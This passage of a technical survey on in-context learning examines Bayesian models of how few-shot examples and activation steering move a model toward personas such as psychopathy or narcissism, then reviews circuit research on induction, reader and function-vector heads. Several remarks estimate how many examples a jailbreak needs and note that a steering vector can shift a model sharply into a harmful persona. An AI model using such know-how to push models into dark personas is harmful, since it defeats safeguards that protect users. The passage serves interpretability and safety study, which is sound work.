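The numerator, including its minus sign, is the deficit that the examples have to make up. For example, with a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent is 2. Without steering, the deficit is 4 and the crossover comes at 16 shots. Steering towards the persona (m = 1) reduces the deficit to 3 and the crossover to 9 shots, while steering away from it (m = −1) raises them to 5 and 25 shots.

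| Shots | Probability at m = −1 | Probability at m = 0 | Probability at m = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The effect of the same change in steering depends on the number of examples. Going from m = −1 to m = 1 always adds 2 nats to the log-odds, which raises the probability by 4 percentage points with no examples, 46 points at 16 shots, and 4 points at 64. A steering vector that seems harmless in tests on short prompts could therefore have a large effect in a prompt that is already near the crossover. Bigelow and colleagues describe the two sides of the crossover as phases and plot the boundary between them on a grid of shots against steering magnitude.

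The number of shots saved per unit of steering isn't constant. Going from m = −1 to m = 0 saves nine shots, and the next unit saves seven. At m = 4 the deficit is gone, so the model needs no examples. If evidence grew linearly with the number of shots, every unit would save the same number.

The exponent also magnifies errors. Overestimating the deficit by 10% puts the predicted crossover 21% too late at α = 0.5 and 46% too late at α = 0.75. A forecast of how many examples a jailbreak needs is therefore less certain than the constants used to compute it, especially when returns diminish quickly.

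If we plot the probability against the number of shots, the crossover comes slightly after the point of fastest change. In the unsteered column, the S-shaped part of the curve is steepest at about 12 shots, when the probability is only 35%. The two points coincide when the horizontal axis is N^(1−α), which is how Bigelow and colleagues draw their curves.

### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues took their yes-or-no persona questions from five sets of 1,000 questions each. Three sets describe psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists call the dark triad. The other two describe a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The persona's answer is yes to half the questions and no to the rest, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

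The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a smaller trial, steering worked best at the twelfth layer, so they applied the vector there. They measured the average probability of the persona's answer at 25 shot counts from 0 to 128 and at 33 steering magnitudes from −10 to 10. Each fit estimated the four constants from 725 of these averages, covering all 25 shot counts and 29 of the magnitudes.

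The results had the predicted form. The learning curves were S-shaped when plotted against N^(1−α), and steering towards the persona shifted them left. The curves were also S-shaped when plotted against steering magnitude, over the range −3 to 3 for the dark triad and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas.

They also tried two quite different tasks. In one, the persona was open to new experiences, a trait chat models already tend to show. The other used sentences from financial news with three sentiment labels, which the prompt rotated so each sentiment had the wrong name. For this task, the steering vector pointed from the normal labels to the rotated ones, and the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

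| Model or task | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation with crossover points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Openness persona | 0.87 | – |
| Rotated sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

The openness result is the weakest. Bigelow and colleagues note that belief in concepts with a high prior can rise more sharply, or level off sooner, than the equation predicts.

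### How demanding the test was

In each of ten rounds, Bigelow and colleagues held out two or three neighbouring steering magnitudes, fitted the constants to the rest, and predicted the whole learning curve at the missing ones. This tests whether the equation can predict the effects of interventions it wasn't fitted to. Overfitting is unlikely because there are only four constants for 725 averages.

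It is also a fairly easy test. Between −1 and 1, the magnitudes were only 0.1 apart. If a round left out 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the fit still had complete curves at 0 and 0.4, so it mostly had to interpolate. Every round also included all 25 shot counts, up to 128, at the other magnitudes, so the correlations don't show whether short prompts would have predicted long ones.

A high correlation can also hide large errors. If every predicted crossover were twice the true one, the correlation would still be 1. Many of the averages also lie on the plateau near certainty, where any curve that has already risen will be about right. Bigelow and colleagues gave the plateau less weight when fitting, but the typical error in shots near the crossover would be more informative than a correlation of 0.97.

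They fitted averages over 100 random sequences of examples and report that the equation fits averages better than raw data. They compare this to crowds of people, who can behave optimally together even when the individuals don't. But averaging distorts the steering constant, a, as well as the shape of the curve. The previous section's two prompts had log-odds of −3 and +1. If steering adds 1 nat to both, the average probability rises from 39% to 50%, an increase of only 0.45 in log-odds. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that steering is less than half as strong as it is. The distortion depends on how much prompts differ, so it may change with the number of shots even if the shift within each prompt is constant.

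### Where the equation fails

The equation predicts that more steering always moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. But in the experiments, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to one half at large steering magnitudes, even in very long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues think such large vectors push the activations outside the region where the linear assumption holds. The magnitude at which this happens depends on the persona, and the equation cannot predict it.

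*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a broader evaluation, found a similar limit. Stronger steering usually made the target concept more evident, but past a certain range the models followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently, so moderate strengths gave the best overall score. A few examples were enough for broad targets, but for very specific ones, more examples often helped little and sometimes hurt. The equation can't represent harm from matching examples because γ is positive.

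Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the belief nonlinearly, their method of building steering vectors may not suit it, or it may not represent the concept. A fit with the parameter *a* near zero would describe the result but not distinguish between these explanations.

Their experiment with vectors from longer prompts is harder to reconcile with the theory. They normally built vectors from single questions, but here they put examples before each question and computed the difference again. A single example made the vector much longer and turned it sharply away from its original direction. When scaled to the original length, the new vectors had a weaker steering effect than the original ones. If examples and steering both moved one belief along one fixed direction, adding examples to the prompts should leave the vector's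 direction roughly unchanged. Bigelow and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and do not explain it.

Later work by overlapping groups of researchers has also complicated the idea of a single direction. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so its output showed its belief about the mean. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Steering the model from 300 towards 500 along the straight line between the average activations for 300 and 700 moved the predicted mean as intended, but also increased the spread of the predictions. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to its original value.

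An independent reproduction, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (LessWrong, 2026), confirmed this difference. The only numbers it failed to match measured how well probes (small classifiers trained on activations) interpolate between means, and the original code didn't produce those numbers either. These results don't contradict the persona experiments, because a yes-or-no belief has no spread to disturb, but they suggest that the equation won't extend easily to beliefs about quantities.

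An equation that describes the prompt only by its number of examples, N, cannot represent a change in the examples' distribution partway through. Sarfati and colleagues tested such a change with the same number lists, switching the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean quickly followed, and its predicted spread settled after about 300 more numbers. By then, a learner that weighted all the numbers equally would still have estimated the mean at about 390.

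### Does steering change the prior?

Bigelow and colleagues go beyond the equation and claim that examples supply evidence, while steering changes the model's prior. Their reason is that the prior in Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the data, and under their linear assumption, steering adds the same term, a·m, for every prompt. For example, they say a steering vector for happiness should make a model act happier even when the input text is sad.

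That is a reasonable way to describe a constant shift, but additivity can't establish it. Bayes' rule adds the prior log-odds to the evidence, so an increase in the sum could come from either. Suppose the prompt opens with a sentence announcing that the assistant is a narcissist. The sentence is evidence because it is part of the input, but it could add the same 2 nats before every set of examples. A steering vector that adds 2 nats would produce an identical learning curve. In Bayesian terms, the belief after reading the sentence serves as the prior for everything that follows.

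The data count against one version of the evidence interpretation, in which steering works like adding k examples to the prompt. Those examples would be discounted like the others, so the evidence term would be γ(N + k)^(1−α). With the constants from the worked example, one additional example adds 1 nat to an empty prompt but only 0.12 nats to a prompt with 16 shots. The probability at 16 shots would then be 53%, compared with 73% for a constant shift. A constant shift fits closely across prompts of very different lengths, which favours it over the discounted version. Fitting both formulas to the same grid would decide between them.

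Steering might also change γ, the weight each example carries. Fitting γ separately at each steering magnitude would test this. A change in the prior leaves γ the same, whereas a change in the weight of the evidence makes the effect of steering grow with the number of shots. The narcissism results make this worth checking, because narcissism had a later crossover than the other personas and responded less to small steering magnitudes. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a weak likelihood signal may explain both, but if steering acts only on the prior, it is not obvious why a weak likelihood would affect the response to steering. One possible link is how they build the steering vector. If the activations for matching and non-matching answers hardly differ, the vector will be short, and a will be small as well.

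The theory predicts that steering adds the same amount to each individual prompt, but the published fits are to averages. Another check would be to compare each of the 100 sequences with and without steering and see whether the shift is the same for all of them. This needs only data that the experiments already produce.

Even a constant shift might not be a change in belief, because the vector could be pushing the later layers towards a certain answer without altering what the model computes from. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) devised a test to distinguish the two. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters to track the state of a small puzzle and write it down after every move. They then edited the activations at one written state and left the text unchanged. If the edit changes the state the model computes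 from, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. In two versions of the puzzle it did so 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

Steering with function vectors, which carry a task from one prompt to another, gave different results. Shih and colleagues used them to restore tasks such as translation into Spanish in prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. The vectors worked, but they were 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts in a Llama model, and 77 times as long in a Qwen model. At the natural length they had almost no effect. In another test, they kept the task but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse to match them, and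 part of it stayed tied to the old label.

The objection about length probably matters less for the persona experiments, where m = 1 is by construction the average difference between two natural groups of activations. The relabelling test still applies, and one could run it by telling the model to answer "no" to statements it would make and "yes" to statements it wouldn't. If steering has raised the model's belief that it is a narcissist, it should answer "no" to narcissistic statements. If the vector instead pushes it towards the answer that usually goes with narcissism in this format, it will still say "yes". The original questions were split evenly between yes and no, which rules out a simple push towards "yes" but not a push that depends on the statement.

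Relabelling can distinguish a belief from a push towards an answer, but distinguishing a prior from evidence requires more than two concepts. If steering raises the prior of one persona among several mutually exclusive ones, the odds between the others should stay the same. Evidence usually changes those odds too. For instance, examples of boasting probably favour a Machiavellian character over a modest one.

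The closest results come from Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate the emotions in short stories after each sentence, and steered it towards one emotion at a time. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The effect on untargeted emotions correlated at 0.65 with their closeness to the target in a map built from the model's own ratings. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) likewise found that concepts nearly orthogonal to the steering vector may stay unchanged while others change.

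So if steering does change a prior, it must be a prior over a whole family of related concepts, which a single term a·m can't describe. We can't tell from the story ratings whether steering changes a prior or acts as evidence, because a story can be both sad and angry. A cleaner experiment would steer a model towards narcissism and measure the odds between two other personas in a forced choice. Unchanged odds would suggest that steering changes one prior, while odds that shifted as they do after narcissistic examples would suggest that it acts more like evidence.

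## Circuits: how a model looks up labels in its prompt

In the belief equations, the evidence from each example is a fitted constant, and the equations don't show which parts of the model supply it. Circuit research starts from those parts.

### Induction heads

The first circuit that researchers proposed for in-context learning continues repeated text. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a passage and the text has now reached "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has copied some information about the previous token into each position, so the position of "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs". A head in a later layer builds its keys from this information. Its query at the new "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", so the head attends there and raises the logit of "Dursley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls this later head an *induction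 head* and defines it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where it must attend to the token that came next last time and make that token more likely.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. The evidence is strong for small models without MLPs, where removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, with about 13 billion parameters, they had only correlations and examples. They also measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which differs from learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared 12 models and found that performance on example-based tasks depends mainly on other heads, which produce function vectors. *How Depth Growth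 and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more, while ablating induction heads hurt the token-loss measure more.

Some induction heads match by category as well as by exact text. Exact copying can't label the parcel sentence in the first section's prompt, because that sentence hasn't appeared before. Olsson and colleagues tested category matching with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stands for one of four categories, each pairing a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At each colon, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, although only about a quarter of the lines were in that category.

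In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of matching in Llama 3 and Falcon models on real classification datasets. In their account, a model encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, merges that encoding into the label token, and later retrieves the labels whose encodings resemble the query's. When they blocked attention from the query to the label tokens in every layer of Llama 3 8B, accuracy with four examples fell by 10 points from 69%. Removing the examples lowered it by 18 points, so some information from the examples must reach the answer by other routes.

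Gao and Gao describe a circuit with the same outline and also identify which heads do each job, specify what the label token stores, and give a formula for the retrieval.

### The prompts and the controls

Gao and Gao studied the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have had no instruction tuning. Most of their prompts contain four, six or twelve labelled examples. The labels are either short symbols such as foo and bar or rare words such as quil and zorp. Some classes are topics or sentiments, and others are surface patterns, such as made-up words ending in -om or -ak.

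Most experiments use pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one sentence, in the labels, or in the query. Because the tokens line up, Gao and Gao can patch any activation from one prompt into the other and measure how much of the difference in margin it carries. To ablate a head, they replace its output with its average over the prompt set. They compare every chosen group of heads with random heads from the same layers and retest the group on newly drawn prompts.

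The choice of controls matters because it is easy to assign a head a role it doesn't have. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One group of heads in a Qwen model looked important for arithmetic with clock times. Ablating the group hurt performance on the task, its activations contained readable information about the task, and restoring the leading head's activation repaired most of the damage. But patching activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, while patching in activations from another subtraction prompt, as a control, raised it by 1.34. So the patch had transferred general context rather than the operation. Gao and Gao's comparable control replaces a sentence with another of the same class, which should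 not change the answer.

### The lookup on one prompt

By the time the model reaches the final arrow in the parcel prompt, the four label tokens hold the following:

| Sentence before the label | Key | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The train was late and the seats were dirty | complaint | bar |
| We laughed all the way home | compliment | foo |
| The hotel lost our booking twice | complaint | bar |
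| The garden was lovely in the evening light | compliment | foo |

The value comes from the label token itself, but the key has to come from the sentence before it, because the label token starts with no information about that sentence. *Writer heads* in the middle layers attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the label's residual stream.

At the final arrow, other heads read the parcel sentence and write its class there. *Reader heads* in the upper layers compare that class with the stored keys, attend mostly to the first and third labels, and copy bar into the arrow's residual stream. The last layers turn this into a higher logit for bar. If no label repeats, the reader heads attend to the attention sink instead. A separate group of heads suppresses the most recent label.

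"Key" and "value" mean the same as in the attention formula, since a reader's key matrix extracts the class and its value matrix extracts the label. The readers are in effect induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

### Separating the key from the value

If this description is right, changing the labels should act through the readers' values, and changing a sentence should act through their keys. Gao and Gao tested both predictions in Qwen. They first swapped foo and bar throughout the prompt. In a separate experiment, they replaced a sentence with one from the other class and kept its label. The table shows the change in margin, in nats, and how much of that change came through the keys and values of the eight most selective readers.

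| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Through keys | Through values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels exchanged throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the same class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

The pattern reverses between the first two rows, which is good evidence that the label token stores two separate things. The third row shows that the sentence's class matters but its wording hardly does. Eight heads carry only part of each effect, but a wider patch gives a consistent result for labels, with the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 carrying 86% of the exchange.

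Patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduces the exchange exactly, but this gives no information about the circuit. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so once the keys and values there match in every layer, the model must compute the same thing at every other position. Gao and Gao point out that this would hold even in a transformer with random weights.

The sentence experiment had much smaller effects in the other models, 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama, on a larger set of prompts. In Llama, the effect passed through the label tokens mainly in the middle layers. Layers 7–13 and 14–20 carried 0.15 nats each, while the layers before and after carried at most 0.04. This fits the proposed order of events, in which the model writes the key after the early layers and reads it before the late ones.

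### How the classes get written

About twenty heads in layers 10–23 of Qwen write the keys. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of them had no more effect than ablating six random heads. For each task, the heads write along a single direction in the residual stream. Both labels share this direction, and position along it is enough to tell two classes apart.

The writing also seems to depend on several layers building on each other. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added this direction by hand on tasks the model couldn't otherwise do. Adding a fixed total amount at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56.

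Models never form a usable key for some classes. However many examples the prompt held, they failed to learn whether a word has an even or odd number of letters, what its third letter is, or rules about digits. Gao and Gao found that none of these features is linearly readable at the final arrow, whereas topic, language and sentiment are. When they wrote the class direction by hand into the query and the labels that matched it, accuracy on word parity rose from 50% to 71%. This shows that the readers can use a key once it is there, but the experimenters had to know which examples matched, so it doesn't show that the model could have made the key itself. The results suggest that on some tasks the learning curve stays flat because the model can't represent the relevant class, and more examples won't help.

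In Qwen, two heads write much of the information about the query's class at the final arrow. When Gao and Gao changed the query to a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 1.33 nats. Patching only the outputs of these two heads, in layers 22 and 23, produced 0.53 nats of that fall, while patching random pairs from the same layers produced less than 0.05. In SmolLM3 and Llama, more heads share this role.

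The direction these heads write is almost orthogonal to the one the labels store, with a cosine of 0.07. The two can still match because each reader multiplies the query side and the key side by different matrices before comparing them. Gao and Gao worked out which directions at the arrow would make each reader attend more to one class of key. The span of those directions contained 64% of what the two heads wrote, compared with 4% for a random subspace of the same size.

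### The read law

The read law describes how much attention one reader gives to the examples whose class matches the query. Suppose the prompt has N examples and n of them match. Adding the same constant to every attention score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so we can set the score of a non-matching label to zero and measure the others from there. The denominator of the softmax then has four parts:

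- The matching labels each have score L, so together they contribute n·e^L.
- The non-matching labels each contribute e^0 = 1, or N − n in total.
- The attention sink has score S and contributes e^S.
- All remaining tokens, such as the words of the sentences, contribute a total of R.

The attention on matching labels is their share of the total:

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + R + e^{S}}$$

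Gao and Gao acknowledge that the algebra is trivial. The empirical claim is that L, S and R are properties of the head and stay fixed as the prompt changes. This is a strong simplification, because it gives all matching labels the same score regardless of wording and position.

A matching label gets e^L times as much attention as a non-matching one. The other two constants appear only in the sum B = R + e^S, so measurements of m can't separate them. B represents everything that competes with the labels for attention.

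A head with e^L = 4 and B = 10 gives the matching labels 24/40 = 0.60 of its attention in a twelve-shot prompt with two equally common classes. The six matching examples contribute 6 × 4 = 24, the other six contribute 6, and the background contributes 10. With six equally common classes, only two examples match, and the share falls to 8/(8 + 10 + 10) = 0.29.

| Classes | Matching examples | Attention on matching labels | On other labels | On everything else |
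| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Tripling the number of matching examples only about doubles the attention they get, because the matching labels also compete with each other. The most selective label-reading heads in Qwen put 0.6–0.8 of their attention on matching labels with two classes and about 0.45 with six. A head with e^L = 9 and B = 12 would give similar shares, 0.75 and 0.45.

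Rearranging the law shows what the data can determine. With N fixed at 12,

$$\frac{1}{m} = \left(1 - e^{-L}\right) + \frac{(12 + B)\,e^{-L}}{n}$$

Plotting 1/m against 1/n should therefore give a straight line. Its intercept determines L, and its slope then determines B. In the worked example the line is 0.75 + 5.5/n, which gives 1.67 at n = 6 and 3.5 at n = 2, the reciprocals of 0.60 and 0.29.

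Gao and Gao fitted the law to twelve-shot prompts with two, three, four and six classes. In Qwen, 140 heads put at least 0.03 of their attention on labels, and the law matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of them. In Llama, it was that accurate for 124 of 125 heads, and the largest error for a typical head was 0.02.

The fit is good, but the test is not very demanding, because two effective constants have to match only four averages for each head. The 0.1 threshold is also easy for weak readers to meet. A head that gives matching labels between 0.03 and 0.08 of its attention will pass with almost any low curve, and many of the 140 heads give them only a few hundredths. The fit is most informative for the selective readers, whose attention changes a lot between two and six classes. The fitted constants also fail on prompts with eighteen examples, so they depend on prompt length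 as well as on the head.

The law describes attention, but a learning curve plots probabilities. To convert attention into probabilities, we need to know how much the label copied by each reader changes the logits.

### Why one reader isn't enough

Qwen has about ninety readers. Ablating twenty of them together lowered the twelve-shot margin by 0.74 nats, while twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. The most important single reader cost just 0.09. Gao and Gao explain this spread with a bound on how much one head can add to the margin directly:

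$$\text{direct contribution of head } i \;\le\; \frac{m_i\,\lVert W^{(i)}_{OV}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Δv is the difference between what the two labels store, and W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices, so their product is the largest difference the head could write if it attended to nothing else. Multiplying by m_i, the head's actual attention to the labels, scales that down. The vector w is the direction in the residual stream that separates the two labels' logits, and the model's final normalization divides by ρ. A head reaches the bound only if it writes exactly along w.

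If each head can add at most β, a margin of M needs at least M/β heads. In Qwen, no head directly added more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four, because one head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. The model used many more when the query's class flipped, with 14 heads supplying half of the change and 46 supplying 80%.

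Two small transformers behave as this explanation predicts. Gao and Gao set one transformer's weights by hand to carry out the lookup and capped each reader's output. Its margin grew from 0.16 nats with one reader to 0.49 with three, 1.25 with eight and 2.53 with twenty. They trained the other from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. Each of its heads can write much more relative to what the task needs, and it developed only one or two readers.

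However, the bound explains less about the readers than it seems to, because it covers only what a head writes straight to the logits. In Qwen's twelve-shot prompts, attention heads in the last six layers wrote 0.66 of the 0.68-nat margin, while those in layers 21–29, where most of the readers sit, wrote 0.14 (the late MLPs subtracted 0.11). When Gao and Gao changed one example's class, patching twenty readers' outputs at the final arrow carried about 60% of the effect. Roughly a third of that went straight to the logits, and the rest passed through later heads and MLPs. The bound doesn't limit how much those later layers can amplify a single reader's output. In Llama, by contrast, blocking the late layers removed none of the readers' effect, so the bound may apply more directly there.

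Amplifying some readers also failed to make up for the loss of others. Doubling the output of three strong readers raised the margin by 0.40 nats on rare-word labels. Ablating the other seventeen in the group of twenty lowered it by 0.89 nats. With those seventeen ablated, multiplying the output of the three by four recovered only about half the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information these three lack, but they do not explain why training spread the work this way. They also predicted that ablating the seven heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3–0.5 nats. It fell by 0.16 nats, and the confidence interval included zero.

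So low output per head probably partly explains why the groups are large, but not fully. Computing a learning curve from the circuit therefore requires adding up dozens of small contributions that later layers then modify.

### Keeping only the named heads

Researchers can test whether a group of heads is sufficient by removing everything else. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call a circuit *faithful* if it performs about as well alone as the full model. Their circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names, came within 13% of the full model's score.

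The answer depends on what replaces the output of the removed heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Resampling is an alternative to zeros and averages that uses a head's output on some other prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the GPT-2 circuit scored systematically lower with resampling than with averaging.

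Gao and Gao had the same problem. When they used averages over ordinary text, their named heads did no better than random heads or no heads, apparently because the replacements pushed the residual stream far from what the later layers normally receive. Replacements from similar prompts with the same pair of labels made the test informative. An early version took them from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, but those prompts still follow the same rule. With that mistake, the 79-head circuit was 0.49 nats above the full model on symbol labels, and after the correction it was 0.28 nats below.

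With the corrected method and resampling, the margins in Qwen were:

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set about the size of the 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figure in the table is 59% for rare words and 49% for symbols. The other 110 heads came from a later search on prompts whose labels were ordinary words. With these heads added, the circuit keeps all of the margin.

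Removing the 963 heads outside the larger set of 189 more than doubles the margin, because on balance those heads lower it. This supports the claim that the 189 heads are enough to retrieve the labels, but the circuit is not faithful in the sense of performing like the full model. On symbol labels, its error of 0.89 nats is larger than the full model's margin. If the two labels shared all the probability, the full model would give the correct one 63% and the circuit would give it 81%. Llama came closer. Its 163-head circuit was only 0.03 nats above the full model on symbols, though it was 0.75 above on rare words.

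The test also covers only the reading half of the lookup. Gao and Gao removed heads only at the final arrow, so all of the model's heads could still write the keys at earlier positions. The evidence for the writing half comes from the swap experiments.

### Where the account applies

The circuit covers only tasks with two classes, short sentences, mostly single-token labels and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao don't claim that it explains how models follow instructions, write long answers or distinguish many classes. They found the same parts in Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and in an instruction-tuned version.

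Most of their tests compare prompts of the same length, so they provide little evidence about whether the model uses the same heads at every point on a learning curve. Evidence from a different task suggests that it could. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced how three models complete patterns such as ABA and ABB with arbitrary words. The models used largely the same heads from one example to ten, while the contribution of individual heads grew by up to eight times. If sentence labelling works similarly, a circuit-based prediction could use one list of heads and model only how their contributions change.

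This scheme is harder to apply to the persona prompts that Bigelow and colleagues used. Those prompts contain up to ten times as many examples, and their answers mix yes and no, so a lookup would need a key such as "a statement this narcissist would make". The model could build that key only if it already represented statements in those terms, and no one has yet looked for such a key at the answer tokens.

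## Circuits: how separate examples combine into one task signal

A reader head can copy a label only if it is already in the prompt, but many tasks need an answer that isn't there. After "Germany: Berlin" and "Japan: Tokyo", the model must recall from training that "Peru:" should be followed by "Lima". The examples show only that the task is to name a country's capital.

### Function vectors

Two groups found a compact representation of the demonstrated task in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that in-context learning often works as if the model compressed all the examples into one *task vector* and then answered using only that vector and the query. They took the vector from the residual stream at the last token before the answer. When they substituted it at the same position in a prompt without examples, the model performed the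 task.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar signal to particular attention heads. For each task, they recorded every head's average output at the last token. They shuffled the example answers so that the prompt no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. The heads that did most to restore the correct answer across tasks are the function-vector heads. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the sum used ten heads.

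Adding the vector about a third of the way through the layers had large effects:

| Model | Shuffled answers | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

These accuracies are averages over six tasks and include only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, raising the rate of antonyms in one template from 0.3% to 68%. Function vectors lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, which suggests that a vector specifies a task and later layers carry it out.

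Yin and Steinhardt controlled for overlap between function-vector heads and induction heads to argue that function-vector heads matter more. In seven of their twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both roles. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removed some of the function vector. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds mattered about equally.

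Some function-vector heads may start as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and no heads changed in the other direction.

These results don't rule out Gao and Gao's reader heads, because both scores could miss them. The function-vector score uses a head's average output over many prompts, so a reader that copies bar for complaints and foo for compliments would average out to a blend of the two. The induction score uses exact repeats of random tokens, so a head that matches by class might score low on it.

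### How the vector changes with more examples

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples and inserted each one into prompts without examples. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from longer prompts restored more accuracy, and this increase roughly matched the increase in accuracy of the prompts they came from. The two exceptions involved counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. The models learned to do this from examples, but even the 32-shot vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy.

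A vector's length is a poor measure of its quality or of how much evidence the model has taken in. In Gemma 3, the vectors tended to become shorter and more alike as the number of examples grew, while in some Qwen3 models they became longer and more varied.

Li and colleagues also found the vector at the colon just before an answer, while activations from other formatting tokens, such as line breaks, almost never restored the task. Yet a linear classifier could identify the task from nearly any of those tokens once the prompt contained one complete example. A "belief" about the task that can be read from a token's activations therefore may not influence the answer.

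### Two stages in Gemma-2 2B

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how the separate examples get into the function vector. They treated a prompt as a sequence of positions: the input and output of each example, the query, and the final separator, where the model starts its answer. They cut the connection between two positions by replacing the keys and values passing along it with those from a prompt of random words. They then measured how well Gemma-2 2B performed with only certain connections intact.

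In the simplest circuit, each output receives information from its own input, and the final separator collects information from the outputs and the query. Nothing passes between examples. This was nearly enough for putting verbs into the past tense but failed badly for capitalizing words:

| Examples | Past tense, full model | Past tense, examples separate | Capitalization, full model | Capitalization, examples separate | Capitalization, outputs connected |
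| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 27% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 97% | 53% | 89% |
| 5 | 93% | 70% | 80% | 31% | 74% |
| 7 | 96% | 88% | 98% | 34% | 91% |
| 10 | 99% | 93% | 99% | 55% | 97% |

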